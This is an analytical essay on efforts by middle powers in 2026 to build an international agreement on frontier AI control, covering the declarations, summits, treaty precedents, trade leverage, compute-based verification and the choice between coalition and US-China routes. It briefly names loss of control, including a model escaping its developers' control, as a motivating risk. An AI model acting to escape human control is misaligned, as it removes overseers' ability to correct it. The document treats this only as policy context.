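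The wording is cautious. The signers asked companies for mandatory testing, which only governments can impose, and a state that agrees to "explore" an institution has promised very little. The signers did not ask anyone to stop or slow the training of new models. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, wanted more. Its policy director responded in *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) by calling for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), three other groups asked governments for such limits.

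The call had 22 signers, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Eleven of the countries are European: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, India and Japan did not sign, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

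Canada, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway and South Africa made up half of the core group for the landmine ban, so the coalition has experience of this kind of diplomacy. But the first signers did not include Austria and Mexico, which took part in all three weapons bans. They did include three of the five states that left the landmine ban.

The group formed quickly and informally. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Støre texted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, an invitation to join, and Carney agreed within ten minutes. Carney has proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. Støre told the reporters that some leaders had to step forward because he heard the American president saying that only beating China mattered.

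### From an online meeting to Paris and Bridgetown

*Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (Zaghloul, 2026) reports that Stubb and Støre held a virtual meeting with leaders from 29 countries on 28 October, and the Norwegian government published a joint statement on how to follow up the call. Interest had evidently spread beyond the first signers, though joining an online meeting commits a government to even less than signing an appeal.

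At a meeting in Paris on 9 November, France, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed a declaration with four civil society organisations and ten companies, including the model developers Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The first list of signatories did not include Google, Meta or any Chinese company. Unlike the weapons treaties, which no manufacturer signed, a declaration of this kind lets a company accept terms that its own government will not sign.

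According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), participants will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. They will publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository for them. They also committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluators checking compliance. The strength of this commitment depends on the national standards, because an American company could claim to have kept it by following weak American ones.

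The French presidency's version of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) lists verification among the most urgent priorities, while the Canadian version leaves the word out. Treaty negotiators might have argued at length over that difference.

Two weeks later the United Nations and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year and to set up independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He complained that governments "are playing catch-up" (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)). Finland's minister Lulu Ranne thought the summit had heeded the September call (Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*). Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said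 participants wanted support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

Participants in Bridgetown also asked for shared regional pools of the chips that train and run AI models, which the September signers had mentioned only in general terms. A coalition that wants members in Africa and the Caribbean will probably have to pay for some of this, much as the landmine treaty offered mined countries help with clearance. Demand for action is broad. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, compared with three in 2017. But the Assembly's votes on autonomous weapons have shown that many governments will express concern without supporting a treaty.

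### Britain's plan for the G20

By contrast, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. On 30 November he named the plan the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

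The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and India, and its leaders adopt declarations by consensus. Burnham is therefore trying to get the states that matter most to agree on one text, which any of them could veto. The result would probably resemble the G20's 2022 declaration against nuclear threats, which did little to restrain Russia. A compact would also be a political commitment, so no parliament would have to ratify it.

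Britain has still kept its links with the coalition. On 12 November it agreed to work with Norway on AI security and international governance (Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). If the G20 blocks the compact or removes its substance, Britain could take the draft to the states that signed the September call, as supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty took theirs to the General Assembly.

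### The one binding text

States have already made one treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. The Council's members negotiated the text with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan. Because the negotiators sought consensus, the United States had a strong influence on the treaty even though it is not a member of the Council.

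The convention requires parties to make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their life. They must assess risks and provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated. The negotiators made three large exceptions:

- A party can choose how to deal with private companies. It may apply the convention's rules to them directly or take other measures with the same aim, a compromise that followed American resistance to covering companies at all.
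- A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, though these must still comply with international law. National defence is outside the scope altogether.
- Research and development is exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing it could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The exception for research matters most for frontier AI. A company could train a dangerous model and use it to design the next one without releasing anything. The convention also sets no capability thresholds and does not require outside tests of a model before its release.

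The United States, Britain, Norway, Israel and the EU were among those that signed on the first day, 5 September 2024. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and at the end of 2025 it still had too few. The Biden administration signed for the United States, and that signature may be as short-lived as the American one on the Arms Trade Treaty, but the concessions that helped secure it will stay in the text.

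### Proposals for a treaty that starts small

Researchers have proposed treaties that a few states could start and that would press others to join. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes an organisation that would certify whole countries instead of companies or models. A country would earn a certificate by regulating AI developers to an agreed standard. Members could refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to export specialised chips to those countries. The proposal is based partly on civil aviation, where an airline can lose access to foreign airports if its government's safety oversight is poor.

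*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Amadori and colleagues, 2025) goes further, proposing that middle powers jointly renounce AI that would far exceed human abilities, verify one another's compliance and apply growing economic pressure to states that continue developing it. Each new member would strengthen the pressure and make staying out more expensive, which is the kind of incentive Barrett recommended.

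The most successful treaty to use trade in this way is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Only 24 states and the European Community signed it at first, and it barred members from trading in those chemicals with outsiders. Today every UN member belongs to it. But the protocol could not enter into force until at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals had joined, so its few initial members already consumed most of them. The United States, the largest producer, was one of its main sponsors. If an AI treaty required its parties to hold two-thirds of the world's advanced AI chips between them, the signers of the September call could not bring it into force.

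### What members could withhold

The coalition's best leverage is its customers. The EU has about 450 million people, and its AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and test for serious risks and to report serious incidents. These rules also apply to American and Chinese companies that offer models in the EU. Since August 2026, the law has allowed the European Commission to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more.

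This leverage depends on what members ask for. Suppose a developer earns $40 billion a year, a quarter of it in member states. If members require an independent test that costs $200 million, the developer will pay, because leaving would cost it $10 billion. If they demand that it stop training larger models in the United States, it may fear that a rival will overtake it and put the other $30 billion at risk. It would then do better to leave the members' market. Withdrawal would also hurt members, whose companies and hospitals might have to use weaker models. A threat to withdraw is credible, since Meta announced in 2024 that it would withhold a new model from the EU because of uncertainty about European rules.

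Chip-making equipment looks like a stronger source of leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the German company Zeiss makes their mirrors. The Dutch and German governments both signed the September call. Without new machines, chip factories could not expand for long, although installed machines would keep running while spare parts lasted. But ASML's machines also contain American components, which gives the US government a say in their export, and an embargo would at first do most of its damage to factories in Taiwan and South Korea. The Netherlands has restricted sales to China at American urging. Restricting exports to put pressure on the United States, which guarantees Dutch security through NATO, would be a far larger step, and nothing in the declarations of 2026 suggests that any member is considering it.

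Members also have land, electricity and researchers to bargain with. OpenAI and its partners announced large data centres in Norway and the United Arab Emirates in 2025, and a host government can attach conditions to a building permit or a power connection. But a company can usually build elsewhere, and the Emirates depend on American export licences for the chips. Researchers are even harder to use as leverage, because a democracy cannot stop them from moving to California. Britain has the most to offer of any middle power, because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, but Britain signed neither the call nor the Paris declaration.

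The coalition's members also depend on the United States. Most run their offices and increasingly their armed forces on American software, and Washington could restrict their access to the best models. A treaty that relies on economic pressure would therefore have to survive American retaliation. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions faced no such retaliation because they threatened no important American industry.

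### How far the weapons treaties are a guide

Dozens of countries once made landmines, and many of them could stop and see some benefit at home. Only a few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, make frontier AI models. In this respect AI is closest to nuclear weapons, and most members of a coalition would renounce something they had no plans to build. France, where Mistral AI is based, and Canada, where Cohere is based, would give up more than the other members, but neither company leads the field.

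The harm from AI also spreads differently from the harm from mines. A mine in Cambodia injures Cambodians, so clearing it helps Cambodia whether or not Russia joins the treaty. The worst risks from frontier AI, such as a model that escapes its developers' control or helps someone make a biological weapon, could reach any country from a laboratory in any other. Kenya and Barbados therefore have as good a claim to a say in the rules as mined countries did, but following those rules at home would protect them much less.

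That difference largely decides whether a state benefits from restraint while its rivals continue. In the example of ten states with a rival outside the treaty, a state left once the rival made restraint more damaging to it. A country that stopped training frontier models while the United States and China continued would lose income and influence and remain exposed to almost all of the danger. But testing models before release, or telling other governments about an accident, resembles mine clearance more than disarmament because it mostly benefits the country that does it.

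Verification would be easier than for autonomous weapons in one respect, because training a frontier model takes a great deal of equipment. In 90 days, 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would perform roughly 3 × 10²⁶ operations, about 30 times the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The site would draw about 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites or an electricity company. But inspectors could not tell from outside whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. To find out, they would need records from the chips or access to the building, and both require the host government's consent.

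Any fixed limit on computation would weaken as AI methods improved. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If an AI treaty took 29 months to enter into force, as the landmine ban did, about 8,000 chips could by then do what 100,000 did when talks began. The paper's range of 5 to 14 months per halving would put that number between about 1,800 and 24,000. Even the fastest treaty in this comparison took too long to enter into force for a single fixed limit to remain effective.

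Negotiators can partly solve this by letting members update the limits. Under the Montreal Protocol, parties can tighten the controls on listed chemicals by a qualified majority, and the change binds all of them without new ratifications. Amendments to the Arms Trade Treaty bind only the states that accept them. A coalition of willing states could agree to a rule like the Montreal Protocol's more easily than a consensus forum could. For frontier AI, this may be a better reason to leave a consensus forum than the chance to agree on a first text sooner.

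Stigma is the part of the method that would transfer least well to AI. Campaigners could describe landmines as weapons that no decent army needed, but they cannot say the same of a model that writes software and helps doctors, and the Paris signatories want advanced AI to be "widely available to all". Stigma might still attach to particular practices, such as releasing a powerful model that no outsider has tested or letting models design their successors without supervision. Human reproductive cloning is an encouraging precedent because most scientists treat it as unacceptable while continuing to use related techniques, even though the UN failed to agree on a treaty against it and adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005. But automated AI research may offer large military and financial gains, while cloning a baby offers no military advantage and very little money.

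### What a coalition could do without the two leaders

The table sorts the main aims of an agreement by how much depends on states outside it.

| Aim | Whose cooperation it needs | Could members achieve it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Common tests and shared results | Developers, for access before release | Largely |
| Reports of serious incidents | Companies that sell in member states | Largely, though not for secret or military systems |
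| Conditions for selling a model | Companies that want the market | Yes |
| Shared chips and expertise for poorer members | Rich members and chip suppliers | Partly, if the exporting country allows the sales |
| Limits on training in member states | Members | Yes, but with little effect on the frontier |
| Limits on training in the United States or China | Those two governments | No |
| Limits on models that developers use only internally | The government where the developer works | No, except in member states |

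Members have begun work on the first row. Canada and Norway set out plans for AI cooperation in March (Norwegian government's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026)), and Britain and Germany have agreed to work together on understanding and managing the risks of advanced AI (AISI's *UK-Germany Joint Statement on advanced AI safety and security*). These arrangements do not need a treaty, but a treaty would add a legal duty to report incidents, which matters because governments may be tempted to hide embarrassing ones. It could also stop companies from playing members against one another by offering investment to the one with the weakest tests.

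Market rules apply only when a company offers a model to customers, so a developer could keep its most capable system for its own researchers and sell a weaker one that passed every test. Members could respond by making access to their market depend on the company's conduct everywhere, including inside its laboratories. Port states did something similar when they turned away tankers without the right certificate, but their inspectors could examine the tankers. A European inspector has no right to enter a laboratory in San Francisco and would need an invitation from the company and permission from its government.

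The case for a coalition rests on these limited aims and on preparation. If a serious accident changed minds in Washington or Beijing, governments would want tested rules at once, and a coalition could have them ready, as Austria had a draft ready for the landmine talks. Delay is also harmful. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched at the General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits to the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI, and governments are about to miss that deadline.

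Opponents can reply that a treaty without the leading developers would take years of diplomacy and give the public a false sense of safety. It could also harden American opposition if Washington saw it as a European attempt to regulate American companies. China proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, so a third group with separate standards might let companies choose the most convenient ones. These drawbacks are much smaller for a treaty on testing and incidents, which the Paris companies have already accepted in principle, than for one meant to force the United States to stop training.

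### Finland's two positions

Critics of the AI coalition can argue from Finland's landmine policy that if Russia's absence was a good reason to leave the landmine ban, no country should limit its own frontier AI while a dangerous rival remains free to build more. Zaghloul notes that a Finnish officer described the planned purchase of new mines nine days before Stubb helped convene the October meeting. Finland has set aside about €100 million and expects to start production by 2028.

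The argument does not show that Finland is insincere. Finland has no frontier developer, so it would give up little under an AI agreement. A country can also consistently reject a rule that binds it alone while asking for one that binds everybody. Stubb and Støre addressed their third demand to all UN members and asked for verification, which was weak in the landmine treaty. In *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), the Finnish president's press release accompanying the call, Stubb said that countries could compete, cooperate or withdraw, and that cooperation was the right choice.

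The comparison counts against the method more than against Stubb. An American official could repeat Finland's case almost word for word, with China in place of Russia, and a Chinese official could do the same about the United States. Finland, Estonia and Latvia accepted that reasoning for mines, so they are in a weak position to tell either government that it should stop first. They can more easily ask both to stop together, but that would require an agreement that includes the United States and China, which a coalition of middle powers cannot make by itself.

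The objection is much weaker for aims that members could achieve alone. If an AI company tested a model for dangerous capabilities or told the Finnish government about an accident, Finland would not become easier to invade. Members would face the pressure that led states in eastern Europe to leave the landmine ban only if the treaty stopped them from using AI that their enemies were using, for example in drones. An agreement on frontier models could avoid this by leaving military use to other talks, but it would then have a loophole like the one in the Council of Europe's AI convention.

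### Starting with Washington and Beijing

The main alternative is an agreement between the United States and China that other states join later. Scher and colleagues propose a strict version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), in which the two countries would lead a coalition that capped the scale of AI training, tracked advanced chips and banned research that could undermine the caps. Verification is central to the plan because neither country trusts the other. Such an agreement would cover nearly all frontier development from the start, which no coalition of middle powers could do.

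An agreement between the United States and China would also be harder to get. The two governments have made one narrow statement of this kind, in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither had to give up anything it wanted. A cap on training would require both to give up a great deal, and each would suspect the other of cheating.

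Middle powers can try to bring the two closer. Carney met Xi on 17 November 2026, a day before speaking at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen, and called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk" (Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'* (2026)). He proposed methods for monitoring AI and sharing lessons from incidents. The Canadian account of his meeting with Xi mentions stronger cooperation but no mechanism or timetable (EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026)).

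The history of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that the two routes can work together. Ireland, which also signed the September call, first proposed limits on the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958. The General Assembly adopted an Irish resolution without opposition in 1961. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical draft treaties in August 1967, and the treaty opened for signature in July 1968. A small state supplied the idea and helped build a majority for it, but the two superpowers decided when a treaty was possible and wrote terms that favoured themselves. The process took ten years, which would be far too long for AI.

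Negotiators could try to shorten it by writing both stages into one treaty. The chapters on testing, incident reports and market access could enter into force after, say, 20 ratifications. A chapter limiting training could wait until states with 90% of the world's advanced AI chips had joined, so that no member would have to limit its training while the leading AI states continued theirs. Such a condition can keep a treaty from entering into force, as it has with the nuclear test ban, but here absent states could hold up only the limits on training.
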